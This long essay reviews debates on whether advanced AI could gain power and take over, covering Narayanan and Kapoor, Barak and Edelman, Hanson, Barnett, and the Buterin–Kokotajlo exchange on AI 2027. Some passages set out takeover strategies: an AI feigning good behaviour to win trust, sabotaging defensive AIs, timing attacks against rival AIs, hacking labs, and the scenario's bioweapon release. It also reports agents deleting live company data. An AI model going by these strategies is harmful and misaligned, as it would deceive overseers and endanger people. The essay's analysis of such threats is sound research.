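He could still be right that intelligence has no single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, defends a similar view. If so, even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and these failures do not show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. A high IQ test score does not show that it has broad abilities, either. But an AI could be absurdly bad at some things and still be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking or designing weapons.

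### What thinking cannot supply

Pinker wrote in 2018 that without human cooperation, even a general AI that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligence that instantly designs a better microprocessor for itself. Somebody would still have to make the chip, which takes a fabrication plant with airlocks and special filters, materials from all over the world and a lot of energy. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, compares the AI to a film villain with a fiendish intellect and a lust for power who is too frail to perform any physical action without a machine or an accomplice.

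But presidents and generals do very little with their own hands. They have power because other people carry out their orders, and an AI could have power in the same way if it got people or other machines to act for it. Companies already connect AI agents to their computer systems, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan mentions in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that agents have deleted live company data. Aaronson includes agents that break out of containment and hack websites among the old prophecies that have come true. Such systems are not much like a brain in a vat, because they already have access to the world. The people who provide that access could in principle withdraw it, but this is a weaker safeguard than the AI having no access at all.

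Pinker also argued that speed helps less than Aaronson's example of a sped-up Einstein suggests, because the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added element doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements. Aaronson objected that the size of the search was irrelevant, because his example started with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through those theories and only then added speed.

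Pinker concluded that making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at their own pace. Aaronson had already conceded that his simulated Einstein could propose experiments but would have an excruciating wait for the results. To a mind running a thousand times faster, a one-month experiment would feel like 83 years. Still, a speed-up far smaller than a thousandfold could be enormous. Yudkowsky guessed a factor of fifty for AI research.

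### From capability to power, and from power to control

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think AI capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely, but they do not expect AI to take control. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, because what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

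According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence fear that more capable AI systems will acquire more power, and that powerful systems will then escape human control. It is possible to intervene at either step. Those who expect a superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that it will want what humans want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power.

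The control methods proposed in "AI as Normal Technology" come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets only the access it needs for its job, so an AI that checks invoices cannot pay them. A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses some limit, as stock exchanges do when prices plunge. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, and monitors can call in a human when it behaves oddly. "AI as Normal Technology" opposes having a person approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. It also expects organisations to make an AI prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be withdrawn and fixed.

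An AI that behaved well to gain trust, like the one Bostrom describes, would pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AIs to catch it. A more serious gap is that they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Armed forces are the most direct source of power over people who resist, and fear of an enemy gives them a strong reason to remove limits on AI that a bank would keep. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that civilian institutions can withhold power from capable machines, but they do not try to show that rival states would do so in a crisis.

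Narayanan and Kapoor support their optimism with a historical argument. Like Henrich, they attribute human power more to knowledge and tools than to brains, and they say that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. In their view, AI is another tool, so it should make people more powerful too. This argument explains how humanity gained power over nature better than it explains how one group gains power over another, which is what a takeover would involve. Technology made both the Spaniards and the Aztecs far more powerful than their Stone Age ancestors, but the Spaniards still conquered the Aztecs.

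In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw on computer science to reach a similar view of human history. A simple computing system can do only certain kinds of calculation. Past a certain threshold it becomes universal, able to carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. From then on, what it can do depends on the resources of the whole system, not on how sophisticated its parts are. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold with language. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was cleverer. They doubt that AI will cross a second threshold and leave humans behind as humans left the other animals. But universality in this sense ignores speed. An old desktop computer and a modern data centre are both universal, but the data centre is far faster, which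 would matter if the two were competing.

If AI makes people more capable, the relevant contest is between an AI acting alone and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Chess is a difficult case for this view. Teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind released AlphaZero, presumably because the human would have nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human chess player can do little better than defer to the machine. They consider chess unusual because it rewards long, fast calculation, and they predict that in other areas, such as forecasting and persuasion, AI will not do much better than trained people.

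*is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a natural worry. People moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, but it is hard to see what they will contribute once machines replace mental work too.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered a related objection from Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. Alexander had argued that nothing about life on the African savanna would have led humans to evolve into the best possible forecasters. They replied that biology does not fix human ability, because better polling data, training and software all improve people's forecasts. That is true, but it does not settle how much of the final performance comes from the person. If a program made the forecast and a human signed it, the human would still have authority but would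 supply little of the ability, and people would stay in charge only as long as that authority lasted.

Narayanan also relies on this kind of authority in his later statements. In his 2026 talk, he describes a race between people with AI and AI acting alone, which he thinks people can "ensure" that they win. He compares future workers to crane operators, who direct a machine that does all the lifting. But he says the framework holds only "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, perhaps through AI that improves itself. In 2025 he and Kapoor had said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. Narayanan now adds, in a note on Anthropic's data about automated research, that human control could break down in a fully closed loop of self-improvement, and he suggests that governments regulate it.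 He still does not expect a sudden explosion. But he and Kapoor have from the start offered their view as both a prediction about AI and a prescription for how to treat it, and people may not follow the prescription.

### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman concede more about machines than Pinker does. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific discovery, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone may build an AI that makes plans lasting years. But they question how much extra intelligence helps with plans of that length.

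They separate short-term goals from long-term ones. In their sense, designing a bridge is a short-term goal even if it takes months, because other people can check the design before anyone builds it. A national strategy for the next generation has a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the country has tried it. Taking over the world would also be a long-term goal, and might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories.

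Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns from intelligence, as happens with computing power in weather forecasting. A supercomputer predicts tomorrow's weather much better than an almanac can. Its advantage is smaller for next week, and for a particular day next year it can do no better than the seasonal average. Small unknowns grow over time until a sophisticated model predicts no better than a simple rule. Barak and Edelman think politics and business behave similarly, and are even harder to predict because people are trying to outguess one another. Extra intelligence would help most with problems that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not yet hopeless.

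Barak and Edelman compare two ways to use AI in running a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to win market share. The human boss can follow the reasoning, watch the market share and drop the idea if it fails. An AI chief executive would choose a long-term strategy that has no short explanation, much as a chess program sacrifices its queen because of what happens in thousands of possible continuations. The board would have to follow the strategy blindly for years before learning whether it worked. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies exist in a world as unpredictable as ours, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

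Barak and Edelman argue that a powerful AI with long-term goals could take control from humans only if AIs with such goals were the only powerful ones in several key areas. Otherwise, people could use AIs with short-term goals to find security flaws, design equipment and monitor the long-term AI. The contest would be like one between a firm run entirely by AI and a firm with a human boss and AI engineers, and they see no reason why the first should crush the second.

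They also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. Suppose that a system gets its reward only at the end of *H* steps, and that each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward at all is

(1 − *p*)^*H*.

A system with a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step would finish a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. An AI also could not practise winning an election the way a chess program practises chess, by restarting from any position and trying again.

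This part of the argument looks weaker than it did when GPT-3 was the state of the art. METR has found that AI can complete much longer tasks than it could a few years ago, so developers have found ways to give systems useful feedback on long work. But someone can check the results of most of these tasks at the end, and Barak and Edelman would still call them short-term. Narayanan also said in a 2026 talk that AI remains much better at work whose results people can verify.

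Two readers of the essay raised objections that are harder to meet. One said that scientists and engineers also follow long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many chief executives plan only for the next quarter. The other reader pointed out that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every long-term strategy that humans could not match, because an AI would need only one.

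If, as Barak and Edelman argue, simple rules do as well as brilliant ones over long periods, an AI can also follow simple rules, such as earning money, acquiring computers and avoiding attention. An AI that planned no better than a competent human but was far better at hacking, engineering and finance would still have an advantage. Barak and Edelman point out that these skills, which make up half of Bostrom's list of superpowers, belong to engineers and scientists rather than leaders. But that offers little reassurance if the AIs doing the engineering want to replace the human leaders. The essay's argument therefore depends on people having short-term AIs about as good as their opponent's, and on those AIs doing what people ask.

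### Whether the smartest people are in charge

Barak and Edelman support their view with data on Swedish men who took the army's cognitive ability test as recruits. The data come from Dal Bó and colleagues' study of who ends up in various elite jobs. Scores are in standard deviations above the average man, and earnings are in thousands of kronor a year.

| Occupation | Average score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
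| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

In the Swedish scores, the average chief executive of a large firm ranked above about 80 per cent of men and the average doctor above about 88 per cent, yet the executive earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast, accurate thinking were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. Professional basketball players in the United States are about that far above the average man in height, but the Swedish executives' scores show no similar gap.

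So the smartest people are not generally in charge, at least in Sweden, but intelligence is still related to who is. The average score of chief executives rises steadily with the size of the firm, and members of parliament score higher than mayors. If top executives' scores varied as much as everyone else's, about 12 per cent of them would be at least two standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2 per cent of all men. A man with such a score would then be five or six times as likely as the average man to run a large firm. The true figure is probably lower, because people in the same occupation tend to have similar scores, but the advantage would still be substantial.

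Comparing averages between occupations is also a poor way to find out what intelligence does within them. Medical schools select students largely by their marks, which raises doctors' average scores whether or not the cleverest doctors cure the most patients. Chief executives don't have to pass an exam. The job may go to someone with ambition, stamina, useful friends and good timing, and people chosen for so many qualities will seldom be the best at any one of them. Barak and Edelman doubt that firms would do better with cleverer bosses, because companies that pay so much would surely have hired such people already. Their argument is reasonable for the range of intelligence found among people companies can hire.

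The test misses much of what helps people lead, such as judging a group's mood or holding a coalition together. Yudkowsky would count these abilities as intelligence because they come from the brain. Barak and Edelman reply that an AI's likely advantage is in processing large amounts of information quickly, which is roughly what such tests measure in humans. That was a fair guess about the AI of the time, but it assumes that the advantage will remain limited to that kind of processing.

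*the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how both sides could be right. Within a group, power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others, which depends more on social dynamics and history than on intelligence. Between groups, the more intelligent ones generally get their way at the expense of others, provided that they have physical opportunities to use their intelligence. For example, a physicist may take orders from less intelligent people in a country that dominates its neighbours because it has so many physicists. The Swedish figures are about individuals within one society, whereas a large population of AIs working together would be more like another society.

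The figures also cover a very small range of intelligence. If Yudkowsky is right that humans differ little from one another, the gap between an average recruit and the cleverest chief executive may be tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a superintelligence. Pinker's point about *g* weakens the sceptics' case here. If we can't use scores that describe differences among humans to predict what a much greater intelligence would be like, we can't use them to conclude that it would have little power either.

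An AI might also differ from a clever human in ways that intelligence tests don't measure. It could think much faster and run as many copies at once, and Cold Takes argues that AIs would be dangerous even with roughly human abilities. A gifted employee who wants to replace the chief executive has one vote, one salary and the same hours in the day as everyone else. These restrictions, more than any limit on what intelligence can do, are probably why the cleverest employee rarely takes over, and they would not automatically apply to software.

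## The case that many AIs and alert defenders prevent a single winner

An employee with an AI's speed and a million copies might well take over the firm, unless several colleagues had the same advantages. Bostrom's takeover scenario omits such rivals. Critics who include them can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the power of intelligence and still expect no single winner, because they think a would-be conqueror would face other AIs of nearly equal ability and people who expected an attack.

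### Why one project rarely outgrows the world

Hanson has made the economic version of this case since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks. The brain handles these tasks with many specialised parts, and he expects capable software to need thousands of good modules too, so there is no one place where an inventor could improve it all. He compares the idea of a single project inventing superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. If told that a powerful thing called industry was coming and that it involved iron and coal, that person might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

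To overtake the world, a small project would have to innovate faster than everyone else put together. Better software may make it easier to write still better software, but firms outside the project would get the same benefit. Selling its discoveries would let others build on them, while keeping them secret would mean losing the income from sales. AI companies have partly avoided this dilemma by selling a model's answers without handing over the model, although rivals can learn something from the answers.

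The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and Hanson suggests in *AI Risk Again* that an economy run by AI might double every few months. But he doubts that one venture could grow from a tiny share of that economy to more than all the rest combined. It would have to stop anyone else from using its key innovation while it grew, and it would have to manage its own enormous size. He grants that farming and industry may each have begun with a single underlying innovation, but large parts of the world then grew together.

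In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he says he expects ordinary capitalism with many suppliers of AI. Some AIs would cheat their owners or even seize a company, as managers and generals sometimes do now, but each venture would be a small part of the world and the others would carry on. *What are reasonable AI fears*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him putting the chance of the sudden explosion that Yudkowsky fears at "much less than one percent". His reasons include that very sudden advances are rare, that advances improving almost every ability are also rare, and that projects rarely keep powerful technologies secret for long. One reader objected that self-improvement would make an advance both sudden and broad. If each of the three conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand,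 but if a sudden advance were always broad, the figure would be one in a hundred.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson draws a parallel with Marx and Engels, who expected each industry to fall to a monopolist and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm benefits from keeping work in-house when that work must be tightly coordinated with its main decisions, but it can usually buy other work from specialists. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI will develop in the same way, as many separate services for tasks such as translating, planning and testing software, none of them broad enough to take over the world. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that a single system trained on a whole task tends to beat one that engineers assemble from parts.

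The success of general-purpose models has shown that Shah was closer to the truth about design. It also seems to weaken Hanson's view, given in a conversation with AI Impacts, that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones. But several companies have built general-purpose models within months of one another, so no single company has so far been the only owner of such a model.

The number of owners may still be small. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe forces that could concentrate the AI market further, and warn that this might lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) gives a less worrying account, describing the industry as highly innovative despite having only a few players. A few may be enough for Hanson's argument to hold, but the protection would be fragile, because a merger that would hardly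 matter among a thousand rivals would reduce three to two.

Hanson's argument also relies heavily on past trends continuing. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that past growth shows a trend but asks what justifies extending it to AI. That is a fair question, particularly because Hanson still placed the transition somewhere in "the next few centuries" after ChatGPT had become famous. He has at least said what would count against him. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he proposes checking whether citations in AI research are unusually lumpy, with a few papers far ahead of the rest, which is a test anyone could run.

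### Whether conquest would pay

Even an AI that could win a war might be better off not starting one. Hanson asks in Quillette why working adults do not kill retired people and take their property. He says economists do not think kindness is the main reason. People fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone who joins the first violent seizure has to worry about being the target of the next. He thinks AIs would have the same reasons not to take property by force.

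Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has turned this into a general argument against takeover. An AI with unusual goals could try to seize everything, or it could trade, obey the law and get rich. Even an AI that could win a war might gain more by trading, because war destroys wealth and even a strong attacker sometimes loses. Human weakness makes an attack easier but also less necessary, because people who are easy to defeat pose little threat.

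Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything worth having, failure would leave the AI with nothing, and an attack would succeed with probability *p*. The AI could then expect 0.8*p* of the original total from attacking. If it could get 30 per cent of the total by trade, it should attack only if *p* is above 37.5 per cent. If it could get only 1 per cent by trade, that threshold falls to 1.25 per cent. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that could gain a lot lawfully, and at present AIs own nothing. He recognises this problem and recommends giving them legal rights, so that they have less reason to revolt.

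Readers of his outline raised other problems. An AI that hoped to build around the Sun and other stars might consider a war trivial even if it set the AI back fifty years. An AI that expected people to replace it soon with a more obedient model might have only a short time to act. Property rights would also stop protecting the weak if those with the weapons stopped respecting them.

Barnett also doubts that any single agent would be in a position to choose conquest. Wealth, military power and company revenue are all very unequally distributed, yet one holder rarely has more than 80 per cent of the total. A reader suggested power among species as another comparison, and humans plainly hold more than 80 per cent of that. Barnett puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years at about 10 per cent, which he calls low. Even without a takeover, he expects humans to become relatively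 powerless, though they would keep legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth. Hanson also accepts that humans might no longer run civilisation.

### Rivals as a deadline

The AIs in Barnett's scenario are willing to compromise. The "battle royale" argument assumes that AIs are not, because each wants to devote the whole universe to its own goal. An AI that wants only paperclips is then the mortal enemy of one that wants only pencils, and even of an updated version of itself that prefers paperclips of a different colour. Bostrom's AI could hide until it was sure of victory, but an AI in a battle royale has to worry that every new release will be another enemy.

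Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that an AI could defeat humanity by attacking at time *t*, and let *N*(*t*) be the number of equally matched AIs, itself included, that would then fight over the prize. Its chance of ending up in control is

*P*(*t*) ÷ *N*(*t*).

Suppose that *P* starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year. If *N* starts at 1 and grows by half every year, the AI should wait a little under seven years, until *P* reaches 100 per cent, when its overall chance of success will be about 7 per cent. If *N* triples every year, the AI's overall chance only falls, so it should attack at once, with a 1 per cent chance of success. The AIs that improve most slowly have the most reason to attack early.

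In a world with many AIs, people would see a stream of hopeless attacks and could tighten security after each one. AIs would inform on one another to win human trust and get rid of competitors. If one AI came close to winning, the others would gang up on it, as players often do in board games. A long, quiet preparation like the one Bostrom describes would be very unlikely.

In the model, rivals only compete, but they might also pool their knowledge until an attack was safe, or sabotage the development of new AIs. Either would make waiting more attractive. The argument also needs AIs that prefer a 1 per cent chance of everything to a comfortable life under the law. Those are the reckless gamblers in Bostrom's account, and they would have little use for Barnett's system of trade. Someone who expects many AIs to keep the peace can argue that they are willing to bargain or that they are unable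 to, but not both about the same AIs.

### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

The most detailed argument for defence responds to *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. It follows two AI developers, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the ending where neither side slows down, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then, in mid-2030, it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is carrying them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

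Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects superhuman AI to come later than 2027 but sets that disagreement aside. He objects that in the scenario the attacker's abilities leap ahead while everyone else's stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario's timeline includes cures for cancer and ageing, and even mind uploading, by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put some sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

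The lamps would give off ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Buterin guesses that better air could cut the transmission of a disease by a factor of 4, that telling people at once that they were infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that a modest boost to the immune system in the airways could cut it by 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A disease about as contagious as measles, with each carrier otherwise infecting 15 people, would then infect fewer than one person per carrier and die out. He also wants continuous sequencing of viruses in the environment, which could reveal a weapon that nobody had seen before. PCR tests find only sequences that somebody already knows to look for.

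The multiplication works only if nearly everyone adopts the measures and the attacker doesn't design around them. One commenter on the essay suggested that an AI would spend the preceding years making such precautions look ridiculous, invent a virus that the standard filters missed, and keep a list of the people to shoot. Buterin says his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), but he thinks neither could bring the sudden, clean victory in the story.

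Buterin doesn't need the defence to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. This is Barnett's calculation applied to an AI that would do well out of peace. But the defence would fail if Consensus-1 already controlled the police and armies, could hack every country's defences at once, or could talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin thinks control of the police and armies could go either way. Governments might all buy their security systems from one company, or they might choose a mixture of local and open-source technology.

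He is more confident about hacking, though many professionals think defenders can do little more than fix flaws as they turn up. In his view, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of bugs, but if everyone had such a tool, developers would use it before releasing their software and leave little for attackers to find. His chart of falling bug rates comes from a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence. The operating-system core seL4 is a better example. It gives each component only the access it needs, and a mathematical proof shows that the barriers between components hold. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, systems that used seL4 withstood attack in a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

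Buterin argues that secure software would be possible in the scenario, which includes 100 million superintelligent copies that think 2,400 times as fast as humans. If those copies could not write secure code for the machines that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes. The argument is good, but defenders might not get the code, because the copies work for the attacker.

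To counter superhuman persuasion, he wants people to have AIs on their own devices that are loyal to them and check what they see. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyst only slightly less capable. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early version. Universal adoption by 2030 would be difficult, but he thinks it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. Hanson had made a similar point in Quillette about advertising. He argued that teams of professionals have long been better at persuading than individuals are at resisting, and that people are protected, if at all, by competition among persuaders and by other teams that advise them on whom to believe.

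Buterin still favours slowing the development of superintelligence, but he thinks helping one trusted developer win the race is dangerous, because nobody could resist if its AI turned out to be misaligned. For the same reason, he sees more risk in opposing open-weight models. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", since a powerful AI could take over the machinery for hunting wolves and use it against people.

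### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) answers Buterin's essay almost line by line. He sees no contradiction in a world with miraculous technology and helpless people. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 buying their competitors, joining them or driving them out of business. The miracles of 2029 would then come almost entirely from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, all working towards misaligned goals. Nobody independent would have the second-strongest AI. He admits that *AI 2027* does not spell this out for the ending in which everyone dies, so Buterin's complaint about the story as published was reasonable.

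Even if a rival survived, Kokotajlo fears it would be too late. He agrees a friendly AI could foil any particular plan, including the biological one, but thinks an AI six months behind would probably lose to a strategy it had not thought of. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making its AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

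His most damaging reply is that the defenders could not trust their tools. In the scenario, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal analyst to put on a politician's phone. OpenBrain's AIs would sabotage any analyst they built, DeepCent's are misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyst anyway. The AIs that people needed to stop would also be the ones making the wearable devices and secure networks. Good software would not be enough either. Even if France kept its power grid safe from hackers, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories.

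Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could transform the world, thought sabotage would be harder to hide. A company could ask its AI and a group of human experts to each list the fifty most promising defensive projects. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have grounds for suspicion and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo compared this to OpenAI's situation. He said many people worry that OpenAI could gain too much power, and outside experts could easily list reforms it has not made, yet people don't agree that this proves bad intentions, and little happens. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that a company has far more leverage over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI would be in a different position, but he had been picturing leaders who trusted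 it.

These replies move the decisive event to an earlier date. In Kokotajlo's version, humanity has effectively lost by 2028, when governments and companies trust the leading AI and let its makers absorb their rivals. The virus two years later only completes the defeat, and he suspects that the real ending would be a messy war. His case therefore depends more on whether states and competitors would allow such a merger than on what an AI could do with germs. Hanson's economics gives some reason to doubt that they would allow it.

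More competitors might not solve the problem of trust. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, remarked in the same discussion that even hundreds of companies would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If a method produces AIs with bad goals, it could do so at every company that uses it. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that defensive AI stays ahead of the harmful kind. If it does, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged? His example is a fair warning that people may not build a defence even when they could.

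### Whether six months is a long time

Davidson's main answer to Kokotajlo was that a takeover, and the physical construction it requires, would take years, so a friendly AI that arrived six months late would still have most of the contest ahead of it. If he is right, even one company solving alignment would help a great deal, and merging every project into one would lose that advantage.

Davidson's point is weaker if the leader improves a lot in those six months. A follower six months behind has a quarter of the leader's capability if that capability doubles every three months, and one sixty-fourth if it doubles every month. The AI researcher Beren, in an essay on worlds with one dominant AI or many, concludes that a leader can pull decisively ahead only if its doubling time is much shorter than its lead. He notes that training a new model has commonly taken three to six months, which leaves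 time for few rounds of improvement in a close race.

Some routes to victory need very little construction. Beren thinks the quickest would be to break into rival laboratories and delete their models, or to plant small errors that nobody would notice. Winning elections or buying up the world's computers would take much longer. He says defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, but suspects a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at attack. Davidson's delay is therefore a good defence against an army of robots but a poor one against sabotage of the few data centres that run rival AIs.

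### What has to be true

Many AIs and alert defenders can prevent a single winner only if followers stay close behind the leader, people install working defences before they need them, and the other AIs don't side with the attacker. Meeting one condition well can partly make up for falling short on another. For example, a proof that a program has no exploitable flaw still protects it when the attacker is slightly cleverer, so good defences make a larger lead tolerable. But close followers don't help if they join the leader, because they then make the coalition stronger.

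A world of many AIs can survive some bad ones if the rest are mostly trustworthy. Beren compares the bad ones to criminals in a society that stays safe because most people cooperate. Developers could also learn from an early failure and improve the next model, whereas people ruled by a single misaligned AI would get no second attempt.

Measures that keep followers close to the leader can make defence harder, though. Open-weight models let small countries and companies keep up, but they also give more people the means to attack. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favours a world of many AIs, counts the spread of cyberattack and biological capabilities among its main risks. It also warns that states might strike first if they believed one project was about to take over. Alert rivals could therefore prevent a single winner by starting a war.

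## How much extra intelligence improves forecasting, persuasion and discovery

Whether a modest lead in intelligence matters depends on how much better the leading AI is than its nearest rival at particular tasks, such as predicting how a government will react, persuading an official or inventing a weapon. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interest.

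Their reason is that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to the limit. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what this means. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. If the chance really is 70 per cent, even a perfect forecaster will score on average

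0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

But a probability can also reflect ignorance. Someone who had seen both parties' private polls might be 95 per cent sure of the result of the same election. The prediction therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty in politics is due to chance and how much is due to information that people have missed.

### From well behind to level

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about forecasting, it seemed likely to hold. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The best models scored better than the site's human crowd but significantly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

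Language models have quickly narrowed the gap with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters were 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best model from October 2025. That margin is small, equal to what a forecaster would gain by saying 73 per cent instead of 70 about an event that then happened. The best models had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year, so the institute expected them to match superforecasters around November 2026.

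According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the difficulty of each set. It planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

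Metaculus runs a better-controlled contest. Ten professional forecasters and many AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

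| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero |

The spring comparison covered 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) retracts that claim and reports that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with Preseen,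 which makes such bots, so he has an interest in the answer, but the leaderboard is public.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the result so far, since neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus team contest shows AI forecasting meaningfully better than trained people. Their explanation, that people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, is much less certain. If it is correct, AI should now level off near the human level. But the scores in autumn 2026 would look the same if AI were passing through the human level on its way up, and the change between the spring and summer tournaments was too small to show which is happening.

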